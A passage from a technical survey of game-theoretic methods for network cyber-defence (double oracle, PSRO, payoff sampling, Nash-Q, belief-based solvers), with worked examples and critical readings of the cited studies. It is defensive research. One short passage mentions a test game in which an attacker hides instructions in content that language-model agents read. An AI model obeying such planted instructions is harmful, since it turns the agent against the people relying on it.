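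*EMAgnet* (Maidment, Lanier and colleagues, 2026) tested this problem by adding useless actions to simple games. In one, a version of rock-paper-scissors, the player had to cross a grid to reach its chosen move and forfeited if it did not arrive in time. PPO with a steadily shrinking entropy bonus learned nothing for about 7 million steps. Early on, the bonus was strong enough to push the player towards routes that led nowhere, and later it was too weak to encourage a mixture of the three moves.

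Their remedy is to replace the uniform magnet with a running average of the policy network's own weights:

θ_magnet ← (1 − τ)θ_magnet + τθ.

As the player learns to avoid useless actions, the magnet gradually stops pulling the player towards them, but it still pulls towards moves that worked in the past. This version converged within 2 million steps. The study is therefore evidence for regularised self-play, though against a plain entropy bonus.

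Tuning is a harder problem for network defence. Rudolph and colleagues chose the best settings for each algorithm by calculating exploitability exactly, which takes their program less than two minutes. This exact calculation isn't feasible for CAGE 2. For larger games, *NashPG* (2025) trains a PPO opponent against each finished policy for 10,000 updates. Researchers could train attackers the same way in a network simulator, but they would have to repeat the training for every setting they tried, and a weak attacker could lead them to choose the wrong setting.

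## Double oracle methods: building up sets of attacker and defender policies

Fictitious play gives every past policy the same weight, including the poor ones from early in training. Double oracle methods also keep old policies, but they choose the weights by solving a game. They measure how each stored defender does against each stored attacker and put the results in a payoff table. The table is like the one for the two-server game, except that each row or column represents a whole policy rather than a single action. The weights come from an equilibrium of this game.

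McMahan, Gordon and Blum proposed the double oracle method in 2003 in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*. Their main example was a robot that plans a route while an adversary decides where to put sensors. Each side has an oracle, a procedure that returns a best response to the other side's strategy.

### The algorithm

1. Each side starts with at least one policy.
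2. The program finds a Nash equilibrium of the restricted game, in which each side can use only its stored policies.
3. It finds each side's best response to the other side's equilibrium mixture. This search covers every possible policy, including those not yet stored.
4. If a best response improves on the restricted equilibrium, the program adds it to that side's set and returns to step 2. If neither side can improve, the program stops.

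The final mixtures are an equilibrium of the full game, because the last search found that no policy of any kind would do better for either side. The program must eventually stop if the game has a finite number of policies.

The table shows the algorithm on the two-server game, starting from "guard A" and "attack A". All the numbers are the defender's expected loss.

| Round | Stored defenders | Stored attackers | Restricted equilibrium | If the defender switches to its best response | If the attacker switches to its best response | Added |
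|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Guard A | Attack A | 0 | 0 (guard A) | 1 (attack B) | Attack B |
| 2 | Guard A | Attack A, attack B | 1 | 0 (guard B) | 1 (attack B) | Guard B |
| 3 | Guard A, guard B | Attack A, attack B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | Nothing |

In round 3, the defender guards A three-quarters of the time and the attacker attacks A a quarter of the time. This is the exact equilibrium, whereas fictitious play was still only close to it after 10,000 rounds.

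The two best-response columns also show how far the program is from solving the game. The attacker's mixture guarantees that the defender loses at least the figure in the first column, and the defender's mixture guarantees that it loses no more than the figure in the second. The game value therefore lies between the two figures, which are 0 and 1 in rounds 1 and 2, and both 0.75 in round 3.

This example is too small to save any work, because the program ends up storing every policy. Suppose the network has another hundred servers, each worth less than 0.75. The attacker gains 0.75 on average from A and B at the equilibrium, so it never has a reason to attack the others. The program still stops after three rounds without adding a policy that guards or attacks them, and the payoff table stays at two rows and two columns. The best-response searches still have to consider the extra servers.

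*Policy Space Response Oracles*, a survey of these methods by Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024), cites a proof that double oracle can need exponentially many rounds in partially observable stochastic games. In the worst case, double oracle has to add every policy.

### Learning the best responses

A network game has too many policies for an exact search. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) introduced policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which use reinforcement learning to find approximate best responses and simulation to estimate payoffs.

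To train a new defender, the program draws a stored attacker at the start of each episode, using the equilibrium probabilities. That attacker plays the whole episode and does not learn, so the defender faces an ordinary POMDP. The program trains a new attacker in the same way against the defender's mixture.

Each training run treats the opponent as part of the environment, so an algorithm such as PPO can be used unchanged. One side is always frozen, which removes the non-stationarity caused by two agents learning at once. The surrounding loop accounts for the strategic interaction by setting which opponents the learner trains against and how often, and it revises those proportions when a new policy changes the equilibrium.

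PSRO is also more general than double oracle because, as Bighashdel and colleagues explain, it can train against mixtures other than the Nash equilibrium. If it weights all the stored policies equally, for example, it becomes a form of fictitious play. The 2017 paper also found that independent learners often fit their policies too closely to the partners they trained with, and that PSRO significantly reduced this problem in partially observable coordination games.

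*PoolFlip* (Cadet, Boboila and colleagues, 2025) applied PSRO to FlipIt, an abstract security game in which an attacker and a defender compete for a resource, such as a password or a server. Either can take control with a Flip, which deducts points from their score, and neither automatically sees when the other has done so. The paper's version adds a Check action, which deducts fewer points and reveals who owns the resource. If ownership earns 1 point a step and a Flip deducts 5, a player has to keep the resource for five steps to earn those points back, so flipping at every step would keep control but lose points.

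They trained the responses with PPO and compared the resulting PSRO defender with one trained by iterated best response. Against a pool of scripted opponents, the PSRO defender earned an average reward of 31, compared with 23 for iterated best response and 13.8 for the best scripted defender. Against opponents it had not faced in training, the PSRO defender earned 32, compared with 14 for iterated best response.

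This is good evidence that training against a mixture helps a defender against unfamiliar opponents. It does not measure the defender's exploitability, because those opponents follow their own rules and do not search for its weaknesses.

Strategy games usually have a winner, but a FlipIt player can earn a good reward while the opponent holds the resource for much of the game. Cadet and colleagues therefore tried basing the payoff table on ownership, which kept the defender's level of control high.

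### What approximate responses lose

Double oracle stops when neither side can improve. PSRO relies on training to find improvements, so it may stop because none exists or because the training was too poor to find one.

Suppose the two-server program starts from "guard B" and "attack B", where the defender loses nothing. The attacker's best response is to attack A and gain 3. If the attacker's training gets stuck on B, the program finds no improvement for either side and stops. It reports an equilibrium with a loss of zero, but the defender's exploitability is 2.25.

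If each trained response comes within ε of the best possible payoff and none improves on the current policies, neither side could gain more than ε by switching. Researchers cannot calculate ε in a large simulator. Bighashdel and colleagues call a result a "resource-bounded" Nash equilibrium if neither side could improve on it with the available computation.

A weak response does less harm earlier in the process. Any policy that improves on the current mixture is still useful to add to the restricted game, and later rounds can correct its faults. PSRO with a Nash mixture still converges in a finite game if training always has some chance of finding an improvement when one exists, but this may take far more rounds than is practical to run.

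A new policy can also overfit to the restricted equilibrium. In round 2 of the two-server example, the new defender trained only against "attack B" and would lose 3 to "attack A". Mixing it with the old defender fixed this in one round, but in a larger game the program may have to train many policies to repair such weaknesses. One remedy is to give every stored opponent at least a small probability during training, even if the equilibrium never uses it.

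PSRO needs new training runs every round, and a policy that took millions of steps to train may end up with almost no weight. This helps explain why it did poorly in Rudolph and colleagues' comparison of algorithms on small games.

### Shaped rewards and competing oracles

Palmer, Swaby and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents*, address the cost of training responses. They add a reward for progress, using a method called potential-based reward shaping. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s), a number that says how promising each state looks. Each step from state s to state s′ then earns an extra

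F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In CyGym, for example, Lanier and Vorobeychik used the fraction of compromised machines as the attacker's potential. With γ = 0.99, raising that fraction from 0.2 to 0.3 adds 0.99 × 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.097 to the attacker's reward, before scaling. If the defender then cleans the machine, the fraction returns to 0.2 and the reward changes by 0.99 × 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.102, so the attacker cannot collect bonuses by losing and retaking the same machine.

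The extra rewards do not change which policy is best. Over an episode of T steps, all the intermediate potentials cancel when we add up the discounted bonuses:

F₀ + γF₁ + … + γᵀ⁻¹Fₜ₋₁ = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The agent's policy cannot affect the initial state, and the designer can set the potential to zero at the end of the episode. Every policy's return then changes by the same amount, whatever mixture the opponent plays. The best responses and equilibria stay the same, but the agent gets feedback at each step instead of only after a distant success. This feedback matters for finding weaknesses as well as for learning speed, as Potteiger and colleagues showed with staged rewards.

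Palmer and colleagues also allow more than one oracle per side, since many learning algorithms for network defence are now publicly available. Several algorithms can respond to the same opponent mixture, and their policies are added to a shared payoff table. The equilibrium weights then show which policies contribute to a strong mixture. This is more informative than ranking them by their scores against one scripted attacker, because an algorithm with a mediocre average score may still produce a policy that stops an attack the others miss.

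*AI vs. AI* (Miles, 2024) reports measurements of exploitability from an earlier stage of this work at the defence company BAE Systems. Exploitability here means how much the attacker's payoff rises when the attacker switches from its current methods to a newly trained response to the defender.

| Simulator | Method of training the attacker | Initial exploitability | Final exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
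| CAGE 2 | PPO | 39.52 | −12.50 |
| PrimAITE, a simulator used in British defence research | Genetic algorithm | 0.01938 | 0.0036 |

A genetic algorithm repeatedly varies a set of candidate policies and keeps the best ones. The payoffs in the two simulators have different scales, so the rows cannot be compared.

A true best response cannot do worse than the attacker's current methods, because the attacker could keep using them. The result of −12.50 therefore means that the new attacker failed to match those methods, although Miles counts any result of zero or less as a success because the attacker has found no better attack. The same kind of training did find a gain of 39.52 against the initial defender, which shows that it can discover at least some large weaknesses.

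### From small simulators to large networks

Reinforcement learning also struggles with the number of actions in a large network. In CyGym, a player can apply an action to any group of machines, and a network of 50 machines has about 10¹⁵ possible groups. Lanier and Vorobeychik address this with DOAR, a version of PSRO that builds these actions one machine at a time. A neural network called the critic estimates the Q-value of each action on each machine. DOAR keeps a few of the actions with the highest estimates for each machine, picks one of them with some randomness, and combines the picks into a joint action.

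This can miss attacks that work only in combination. For example, compromising either of two machines alone might be of little use, while compromising both would give access to a database. Lanier and Vorobeychik accept this limitation because the loop needs only an improved response to continue, though a missed combination could also make the loop stop too early.

They tested DOAR on a scenario based on Volt Typhoon, a state-sponsored group that US agencies say has been breaking into American infrastructure since at least 2021. At the start, 40% of the active machines are compromised. The table shows the payoffs when the attacker uses its DOAR strategy and has one zero-day exploit.

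| Defender | Defender's payoff | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| DOAR | −32.4 | 612 |
| Random actions | −73.2 | 645 |
| No defence | −108.4 | 954 |
| Fixed schedule | −1,500.1 | 780 |

The fixed schedule scans the network every 7 days and resets it every 30. Compared with no defence, this hurts the attacker, but it hurts the defender far more because resets destroy useful work. Both can lose because the game is general-sum. DOAR's defender protected the network less when work became more valuable or defence more expensive.

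As theory predicts, the attacker's equilibrium strategy was not the best choice against every defender. In the version without a zero-day, it gained 840 against the fixed schedule, while random attacks gained about 1,044. Overall, the tests only weakly support Lanier and Vorobeychik's claim to have found an approximate equilibrium, because random or inactive opponents are easy to beat.

DOAR still scores actions on every machine. Lanier and Vorobeychik (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games*, introduced MetaDOAR, which first selects a few machines that seem relevant. It describes machine i by a vector zᵢ, based on its connections, whether the player can see it and whether the attacker owns it. Another vector, h(o), summarises the player's current observation o. The machine's score is

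zᵢ · h(o) + b,

where b is a learned constant. Training raises the scores of machines that MetaDOAR selected when rewards were high and lowers them when rewards were low. DOAR then considers actions only on the k machines with the highest scores. In a network of M machines,

k = max(1, α⌈log₁₀ max(10, M)⌉),

where the brackets mean rounding up. With α = 1, as in the main experiments, MetaDOAR selects three machines out of 1,000 and five out of 20,000. It also stores recent Q-values so that the critic does not have to recalculate them when a similar situation recurs. When a machine changes, the program discards the stored values for that machine and its neighbours.

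Ignoring machines can cost the player something at each decision. Let Δ_max be the largest possible loss in Q-value from leaving out the best action in any state. Lanier and Vorobeychik prove that the resulting policy falls short of a best response by at most

Δ_max / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, the total loss can be up to 100 times the largest loss at one decision. The proof assumes that MetaDOAR picks the best remaining action using exact Q-values and that the player can eventually work out the state from its observations. The proof does not cover errors from reusing stored values.

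The experiments compared several ways of computing responses. The table gives the average utility per machine, with error bars from two training runs.

| Machines | Independent PPO | DOAR | MetaDOAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36.22 ± 20.83 | 24.88 ± 24.86 | 51.52 ± 23.49 |
| 50 | 2.00 ± 1.00 | 0.008 ± 0.002 | 2.97 ± 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.75 ± 0.00 | 0.996 ± 0.245 | 1.50 ± 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.060 ± 0.008 | 0.070 ± 0.020 | 0.140 ± 0.007 |
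| 10,000 | 0.003 ± 0.003 | 0.006 ± 0.001 | 0.010 ± 0.002 |

MetaDOAR had the highest average at every size. Its advantage over independent PPO was clearest at 100 and 1,000 machines, while at 10 machines the error bars overlap widely. The tests with 20,000 machines measured only speed and memory, so they show that MetaDOAR can run on a network that large but not how well it plays there. The multi-agent reinforcement learning methods, including independent PPO, ran out of memory at that size.

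These results do not show that double oracle beats independent learning. Lanier and Vorobeychik gave every method the same number of double-oracle rounds, so they tested independent PPO as an oracle inside the loop. They also tuned the other methods at most once, on the 10-machine network, which may have put those methods at a disadvantage on larger networks.

The measure is also a problem because it appears to average the attacker's and defender's utilities, as the paper's graph of convergence does. A high average is weak evidence that the defender would resist a new attacker. The experiments probably used general-sum rewards, although the paper describes the game as zero-sum, because the two players' average utility in a zero-sum game is always zero. At most, the results support the conclusion that selecting a few machines reduces the computation needed to find responses without an obvious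 loss of quality. On 1,000 machines, selecting 3, 15 or 150 of them produced similar utilities of 138.7, 138.9 and 135.1.

### Filling in the payoff table

Even if responses are trained faster, the program still has to play every stored attacker against every stored defender. With n_D defenders and n_A attackers, the payoff table has n_D × n_A cells, so 10 policies on each side give 100 cells. Adding one policy to each side then takes two training runs but creates 21 new cells, and each cell needs many simulated episodes to average out chance.

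In *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, Lanier and colleagues reduce this cost with regret-weighted payoff sampling (RWPS). It simulates the cells that are most likely to affect the equilibrium and predicts the rest:

1. The program gives each policy a numerical description, such as its typical actions in a fixed set of situations.
2. It trains several small neural networks to predict payoffs from these descriptions, using every cell it has simulated so far. Their average fills the missing cells, and their disagreement, σ̂ᵢⱼ, measures the uncertainty.
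3. It solves many plausible versions of the table to estimate how often each defender i and attacker j appears at equilibrium. These probabilities are p̃ᵢ and q̃ⱼ, with a little weight reserved for policies that seem useless.
4. It usually simulates the missing cell with the highest score, p̃ᵢ × q̃ⱼ × σ̂ᵢⱼ, and occasionally picks a cell at random.

A pair of policies with probabilities of 50% and 20% and an uncertainty of 0.3 scores 0.03. If both probabilities are 1%, the score is only 0.00009 even with an uncertainty of 0.9. The random choices help catch a policy whose payoffs are unexpected even though its description looks familiar.

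The method deliberately leaves some cells inaccurate, so it needs an error bound that ignores the cells that don't matter. Let D be the table of true defender payoffs and D̂ the estimated one, with larger numbers better for the defender. Let p̂ and q̂ be the defender's and attacker's mixtures at the estimated equilibrium. The most the defender could really gain by switching to another stored policy is its regret. The standard bound is

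regret ≤ 2 × max |D̂ᵢⱼ − Dᵢⱼ| + ε_solve,

where the maximum runs over every cell and ε_solve is the error left by the program that solved the estimated game. A single bad cell can make this bound useless. Lanier and colleagues prove that

regret ≤ 2 × maxᵢ Σⱼ q̂ⱼ |D̂ᵢⱼ − Dᵢⱼ| + ε_solve.

The errors in each row count only in proportion to how often the attacker uses the corresponding policy. Because p̂ was a best choice according to the estimates, switching to policy i can help only if the estimates made i look worse than it is or made the current mixture look better than it is. The factor of 2 allows for both mistakes, which depend only on the attacker policies in q̂.

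Suppose the estimates are wrong by 0.3 against an attacker that makes up 10% of the mixture and by 0.01 against all the others. The standard bound is 0.6, ignoring ε_solve. The new bound is 2 × (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.078. An equivalent bound applies to the attacker.

Predicted payoffs stop mattering altogether once the program has simulated every defender against each attacker in the mixture and every attacker against each defender in the mixture. If the mixtures contain s_D defenders and s_A attackers, this takes

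n_D s_A + n_A s_D − s_D s_A

cells. With 21 policies on each side and two in each mixture, the number is 80 out of 441. With 12 in each mixture it rises to 360, so the saving depends heavily on how many policies the equilibrium uses.

Lanier and colleagues tested the method on two games in twelve-round PSRO runs, during which each side's set grew from 3 to 14 policies. In one game, each policy had a hidden quality score. The other was Colonel Blotto, in which players divide soldiers among battlefields. The table shows final exploitability as a fraction of the payoff range.

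| How the program filled the table | Hidden-quality game | Colonel Blotto | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RWPS | 0.024 | 0.082 | 256 |
| Minimum-regret-first search, an older method | 0.091 | 0.222 | 256 |
| Random cells, without learned predictions | 0.113 | 0.293 | 256 |
| Every cell | 0.036 | 0.045 | 784 |

RWPS matched the full table in the hidden-quality game with a third of the simulation. It scored slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. It did worse than the full table in Colonel Blotto, where the equilibrium uses more policies. The learned predictions accounted for 62% of its advantage over random sampling, and the choice of cells accounted for the other 38%.

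RWPS also did well on two network games. In CyGym, the table started with five policies per side, and adding a sixth to each side left 11 new cells to fill. RWPS reached its lowest exploitability after simulating one of them. A version that made the same predictions but chose cells at random did about as well, so the scoring rule added little. The second game is new, and its machines are language-model agents. The attacker hides instructions in content that the agents read. The scoring rule mattered more in this game, where RWPS again needed one cell and random selection needed four.

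These tests measure exploitability against the policies already in the table. Low exploitability means that RWPS solved the restricted game accurately, but the tests cannot detect an attack that the attacker's oracle failed to find.

### Guiding language-model agents

An equilibrium can also be used to advise an agent rather than train it. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, use a language model to turn an attack's logs into a graph of possible routes to a target. A program then computes the equilibrium of a zero-sum game on this graph, in which the attacker advances unseen and the defender chooses where to inspect. A language-model agent receives a summary of the result in its prompt and uses it to plan its next actions.

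In 44 attempts to exploit a known vulnerability, the success rate was 20.0% without the summary and 42.9% with it. This difference could easily be due to chance, even if the attempts were split evenly between the two conditions. In contests where each team both attacked and defended, a team whose attacker and defender shared one graph won 55% of games, while its opponent, which used separate graphs, won 15%. That advantage may come from the shared information rather than from the equilibrium.

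Seven of the nine researchers work for Alias Robotics, which develops the agent software used in the tests, so the company has an interest in the results. The approach also lacks the guarantees of an equilibrium policy, because the graph may leave out routes and the language model may not follow the advice.

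## Modelling the opponent's choices and beliefs directly

Even in double oracle methods, each learner treats its opponent as part of the environment. A defender can instead include the attacker in its model. It can estimate a value for every pair of actions, one for itself and one for the attacker, compute its belief from the strategy it expects the attacker to use, or form a conjecture about how the attacker plans. All of these approaches need more information than independent learning.

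### Solving a small game in every state

Ordinary Q-learning gives each of the defender's actions one value, which averages over whatever the attacker happened to do. Minimax-Q, which Littman compared with it on simulated football, gives a separate value, Q(s, d, a), to each combination of a defender action d and an attacker action a. The values for one state form a payoff table like the one for the two-server game. Where Q-learning takes the largest value in the next state, minimax-Q solves that state's table:

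V(s′) = max_π min_a Σ_d π(d) Q(s′, d, a),

Q(s, d, a) ← Q(s, d, a) + α [r + γV(s′) − Q(s, d, a)].

Here π is a mixture of the defender's actions, and linear programming finds the best one. Suppose the next state is the two-server game, which is worth −0.75 to the defender. If the old estimate is −5, the reward is −1, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, then the target is −1 + 0.9 × (−0.75) = −1.675, and the estimate rises to about −4.67. An independent learner that had only seen attacks on B would value the next state at 0, because it would expect to guard B and lose nothing.

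Minimax-Q works only for zero-sum games. Junling Hu and Michael Wellman extended it to general-sum games with Nash-Q, which keeps a table for each player i and uses that player's payoff at a Nash equilibrium of the tables:

Vᵢ(s′) = Σ_d Σ_a π*(d) σ*(a) Qᵢ(s′, d, a),

where π* and σ* are the equilibrium mixtures. The update is otherwise the same. To maintain both tables, a learner has to see the other side's rewards as well as its actions. A general-sum table can also have several equilibria with different payoffs, and the estimates are only consistent if both players use the same one. Hu and Wellman could therefore prove convergence only under restrictive conditions. In a zero-sum game all equilibria have the same value, and Nash-Q reduces to minimax-Q.

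These tables grow quickly. A CAGE 2 defender has 145 actions, so against an attacker with 50 actions its table would need 7,250 values for every state. A network defender also sees neither the state nor the attacker's actions.

### The Nash Q-Network

Xie, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Nash Q-Network for Multi-Agent Cybersecurity Simulation*, deal with both problems by using neural networks and by giving the learner extra information during training. A critic network receives both sides' observations and produces the whole table of joint action values. The attacker and the defender each have a separate policy network that receives only that side's observations, so the defender can act without the critic once training ends. Training repeats three steps:

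1. The two policies play each other in many copies of the simulator at once.
2. The program updates the critic from the results.
3. For each situation in the batch, it computes an equilibrium of the critic's table and moves each policy towards its side of that equilibrium.

Xie and colleagues found the equilibrium values used in Nash-Q's target too volatile early in training, so their critic's target uses the average value under the two current policies instead. The table therefore estimates the value of each pair of actions if both sides then follow their current policies, and the convergence results for Nash-Q do not apply.

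Partial observation causes a further difficulty because averaging equilibria from games in which the defender knows everything can give a poor policy for a defender with less information. Suppose, in a variation on the two-server game, that the attacker has an exploit for only one of the servers and knows which, while the defender considers both equally likely. The critic receives the attacker's observations, so its equilibrium is to guard A when the exploit works on A and B when it works on B. The defender's policy cannot distinguish the two cases. If it learns to imitate both answers, it guards each server half the time and loses 1 point on average, whereas always guarding A would lose only 0.5.

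Xie and colleagues trained both sides on CAGE 2 for 1,000 epochs of 64 episodes, then tested the defender against B-line. The defender's average score settled at about −5,663 per 1,000-step episode, with a standard deviation of about 4,350. CARDIFF-PPO, by comparison, lost 13.69 points against B-line in 100 steps. The episode lengths differ and Xie and colleagues used a modified simulator, but a loss equivalent to 566 points per 100 steps is still very poor. The attacker disrupted the operational server an average of 107.1 times per episode. The paper presents these disruptions as evidence of the defender's "offensive effectiveness", although by its own definition the measure counts the attacker's successes.

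The paper also concludes that its policies consistently beat a heuristic baseline, but it reports no score for such a baseline. Dartmouth, where the work was done, describes the defender as robust "against an adaptive attacker". The defender trained with a learning attacker but was tested against a fixed script, so the test could not show whether the defender was hard to exploit.

### Games in which only the attacker sees the state

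A one-sided partially observable game explicitly models the defender's limited information. The attacker sees the full state and everything the defender sees, while the defender receives only observations such as alerts. This assumption is cautious because a defender that can win against an attacker who sees everything can also win against one who sees less, as Khakpour and Parker (2022) point out in *Partially-Observable Security Games for Automating Attack-Defense Analysis*.

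The assumption also simplifies the mathematics, because the attacker never has to guess the defender's belief. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* notes that both players can compute this belief, since the attacker has all the information that goes into it.

The defender's belief still depends on the attacker's strategy, as it did when the defender assumed that an intruder was noisy. In a POMDP the designer supplies that strategy, but here it has to come out of the solution. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a case in which both sides see the network and each other's past actions, and only the attacker's goal is hidden. If b(θ) is the probability of goal θ, then after the attacker takes action a in state s the defender's belief becomes

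b′(θ) ∝ σ(a | s, θ) b(θ).

Suppose the attacker is equally likely to want the data on server A or on server B. If it scans its real target first 90% of the time, a scan of A raises the probability that it wants A from 50% to 90%. If an attacker that wants B instead feints by scanning A first 60% of the time, the same scan raises that probability only to 60%. How often the attacker chooses to feint depends on what the defender will infer, and the right inference depends on how often the attacker feints, so the two must be computed together.

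### Value iteration over beliefs

Solvers find the strategy and the belief together. Let L(b) be the defender's expected future loss when its belief is b and both sides play optimally. Horák, Bošanský and colleagues (2019), in *Compact Representation of Value Function in Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, give an equation that, written in terms of losses, is

L(b) = max_σ min_π E[loss now + γL(b′)],

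where σ and π are the two sides' strategies for the current step. The next belief, b′, depends on the defender's action, the next observation and σ. An attack that does more damage now may also reveal more, and the equation weighs one against the other.

There are infinitely many possible beliefs, so a solver needs a way to generalise from the ones it has examined. Take again the attacker who has an exploit for only one server, and let b be the probability that it works on A. Guarding A loses 1 − b on average and guarding B loses 3b, so

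L(b) = min(1 − b, 3b).

Each option's loss is a straight line in b, and the defender's loss is the lower of the two. It is zero when the defender is certain and reaches its maximum of 0.75 at b = 1/4.

The same shape appears in larger games. Because the attacker sees the state, each defender plan has a worst-case loss in each state. The plan's worst-case loss at belief b is the average of these losses weighted by b, so it is again linear in b. A plan found at one belief therefore gives an upper bound on the lowest loss the defender can guarantee at any other belief. The solver can get a lower bound by interpolating between beliefs it has already examined, because the lowest guaranteed loss between two beliefs is never less than the weighted average of those at each.

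Heuristic search value iteration (HSVI) uses these bounds to decide where to look next:

1. The program starts at the initial belief, with rough upper and lower bounds on the loss.
2. It solves the one-step game at the current belief by linear programming, using the bound more favourable to the attacker for everything that happens afterwards.
3. Of all the beliefs that could follow, it moves to the one where the gap between the bounds most exceeds the permitted error.
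4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the gap is small enough, and tightens both bounds at every belief on the path.
5. It returns to the initial belief and starts again, until the bounds there differ by no more than ε.

For discounted one-sided games, this procedure is guaranteed to come within ε of the game value.

The defender also needs a way to act safely if the attacker departs from the equilibrium, because the defender's belief will then be wrong. Zhang and colleagues' defender carries forward a vector instead of a belief, with one number for each possible goal of the attacker. The vector comes from a second version of the game, in which the attacker chooses its own goal. The resulting strategy has to protect against every goal at once, so the defender doesn't have to guess how often the attacker feints.

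### How large a network the solvers can handle

Horák and colleagues tested the approach on an attacker moving through a network towards a target. At each stage the attacker picks a route from any infected machine, and the defender places a honeypot, or trap, on one connection. The honeypot makes that connection harder to use and reveals an attacker who crosses it. The attacker can then change its route, and the defender can move the honeypot.

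The state is the set of infected machines, so the number of states roughly doubles with each machine added. A network of 11 machines has up to 513 states and one of 17 has up to 32,769. The original solver ran out of memory on half of the 11-machine networks.

Their remedy is to store only the probability that each machine is infected, which takes 17 numbers for the larger network. This discards information about which infections occur together. For example, if two machines each have a 50% chance of infection, the attacker might always hold either both or neither, or might always hold exactly one. The solver assumes whichever possibility is worst for the defender, so its result is still a valid guarantee. It handled all the 17-machine networks with less than 1 GB of memory. On networks of 5 to 10 machines, which the original solver could still handle, the simplification worsened the result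 by at most about 1%.

These networks are still tiny, even though the games belong to an easier class. *Solving Zero-Sum One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2020) covers only one-sided games because general partially observable games are computationally intractable. *HSVI can solve zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Delage, Dibangoye and colleagues, 2022) extends HSVI to zero-sum games in which neither side sees everything. It proves that the algorithm comes within ε of a solution in finite time, though that time may be far too long for a realistic network. *An ε-Optimal Sequential Approach for Solving zs-POSGs* (2026) continues work on such solvers.

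### Removing the attacker's hidden steps

Khakpour and Parker avoid modelling beliefs by turning a one-sided game into one that the defender can fully see. Their program scans a network for vulnerabilities and builds an attack graph, which records the steps each exploit makes possible. It then merges each sequence of hidden steps with the visible step that follows. For example, if a hidden step succeeds 92% of the time and the visible step after it succeeds 74% of the time, the new game has a single visible step that succeeds 68% of the time. A standard tool for checking probabilistic models then finds the defender's best strategy.

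They prove that the two games give the same answer if everything that can trigger a defence is visible and the defender's objective doesn't refer to hidden facts or the number of steps. For example, the objective can be "block the attack with probability at least 0.6", but not "block it within ten steps".

In a case study with four hosts, a defender able to respond to only two types of attacker action could guarantee a 0.31 probability of blocking the attack. This probability rose to 0.67 with four types and 0.68 with six. For a tax system running on this network, the lowest combined cost of defence and damage fell from 732 with two types to 277 with four and 205 with six. Most of the benefit therefore came from the first two additional types, which can help someone decide where to install sensors.

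Khakpour and Parker also analysed a real network with 16 hosts and 155 types of vulnerability. Checking a model with about 1.4 million states took around two minutes. Hiding more of the attacker's actions made the game smaller. In one experiment, hiding four actions reduced it from about 9.7 million states and transitions to 0.6 million. The largest attack graphs with many defences still produced too many states to analyse. The number of states depends mostly on how many vulnerabilities an attacker can chain together, which need not increase with the number of machines.

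The drawback of this speed is that the defender cannot act on suspicion. Khakpour and Parker argue that nobody can react to an invisible action, and suggest moving the defence to an earlier visible step, which may be more expensive. A defender with a belief about whether an intruder is present could instead inspect a quiet host once the probability is high enough. The players also take turns in this model, so the defender has no reason to randomise. The model therefore cannot represent the two-server game, where both sides choose at once.

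### Beliefs about beliefs

When the attacker also has a partial view, the defender must estimate the attacker's beliefs as well as the state of the network. Suppose the defender has installed a decoy on server A. Whether the attacker goes there depends on how likely the attacker thinks a decoy is. That belief depends on what the attacker thinks the defender believes, and so on without end. One-sided games avoid this regress because the attacker knows the defender's belief exactly.

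Interactive POMDPs, which Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi introduced in 2005, stop the regress at a chosen depth. The defender's hidden state includes both the network and a model of the attacker:

interactive state at level k = (network state, level k − 1 model of the attacker).

A level-k defender's model of the attacker contains the attacker's belief, its aims and its level k − 2 model of the defender. At level 0, an agent treats the other side as part of the environment. To update its belief, a level-1 defender predicts what each possible attacker would do, checks those predictions against its alerts, and works out what each attacker would have learned from its own observations.

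The last step takes a lot of computation. If an attacker can receive five different observations at every time step, a single starting belief can lead to 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, different beliefs after ten time steps. Each further level repeats the problem inside the previous one.

Solving an interactive POMDP also gives a best response to the assumed models rather than an equilibrium. In the two-server game, reasoning one level deeper at a time leads to the same cycle as alternating best responses. Backhaus and colleagues used similar levels to describe how people reason, and an interactive POMDP makes most sense for that purpose. It can represent an attacker who holds a mistaken belief, which an equilibrium model usually cannot. But a defender who relies on it may do badly against an attacker who reasons a level deeper than expected.

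### Learning with a possibly wrong model

Hammar, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures*, let both sides have mistaken models of the game and revise them during play. They give the example of NotPetya, malware that spread worldwide in 2017. Researchers first took it for a version of the Petya ransomware, and many organisations responded as they would to ransomware, although its purpose was destruction. The mistake delayed an effective response.

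Their game has N servers, and the state is the number the attacker has compromised. At each step the attacker either waits or tries to compromise another server. The defender either waits or recovers all the servers, which interrupts service. The defender's penalty for waiting grows with the number of compromised servers. The attacker sees everything, while the defender sees only a weighted count of alerts.

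With one server, the best responses are threshold rules like those in the optimal stopping game, and HSVI can compute an equilibrium. The defender's expected cost is highest when it believes the probability of a compromise is about 35%. The expected cost is lower at 50%, where recovering the server is more clearly the right choice. With more servers or more possible alert counts, computing an equilibrium soon becomes impractical. Hammar and colleagues therefore developed conjectural online learning (COL), which does not compute an equilibrium in advance.

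The defender starts with a set of candidate values for whatever it doesn't know about the game, such as the probability that an attack succeeds. It has another set for the attacker's lookahead, the number of steps the attacker plans ahead. At every step the defender

1. uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each candidate from the latest alerts;
2. draws one conjecture about the game and one about the attacker's lookahead from these probabilities;
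3. updates its belief about the number of compromised servers, using the attacker strategy it has conjectured;
4. works out what an attacker with the conjectured lookahead would do next;
5. chooses its own action by rollout.

Rollout compares possible actions over the next ℓ steps and estimates the cost after that by assuming the defender goes back to a simple base strategy. It minimises

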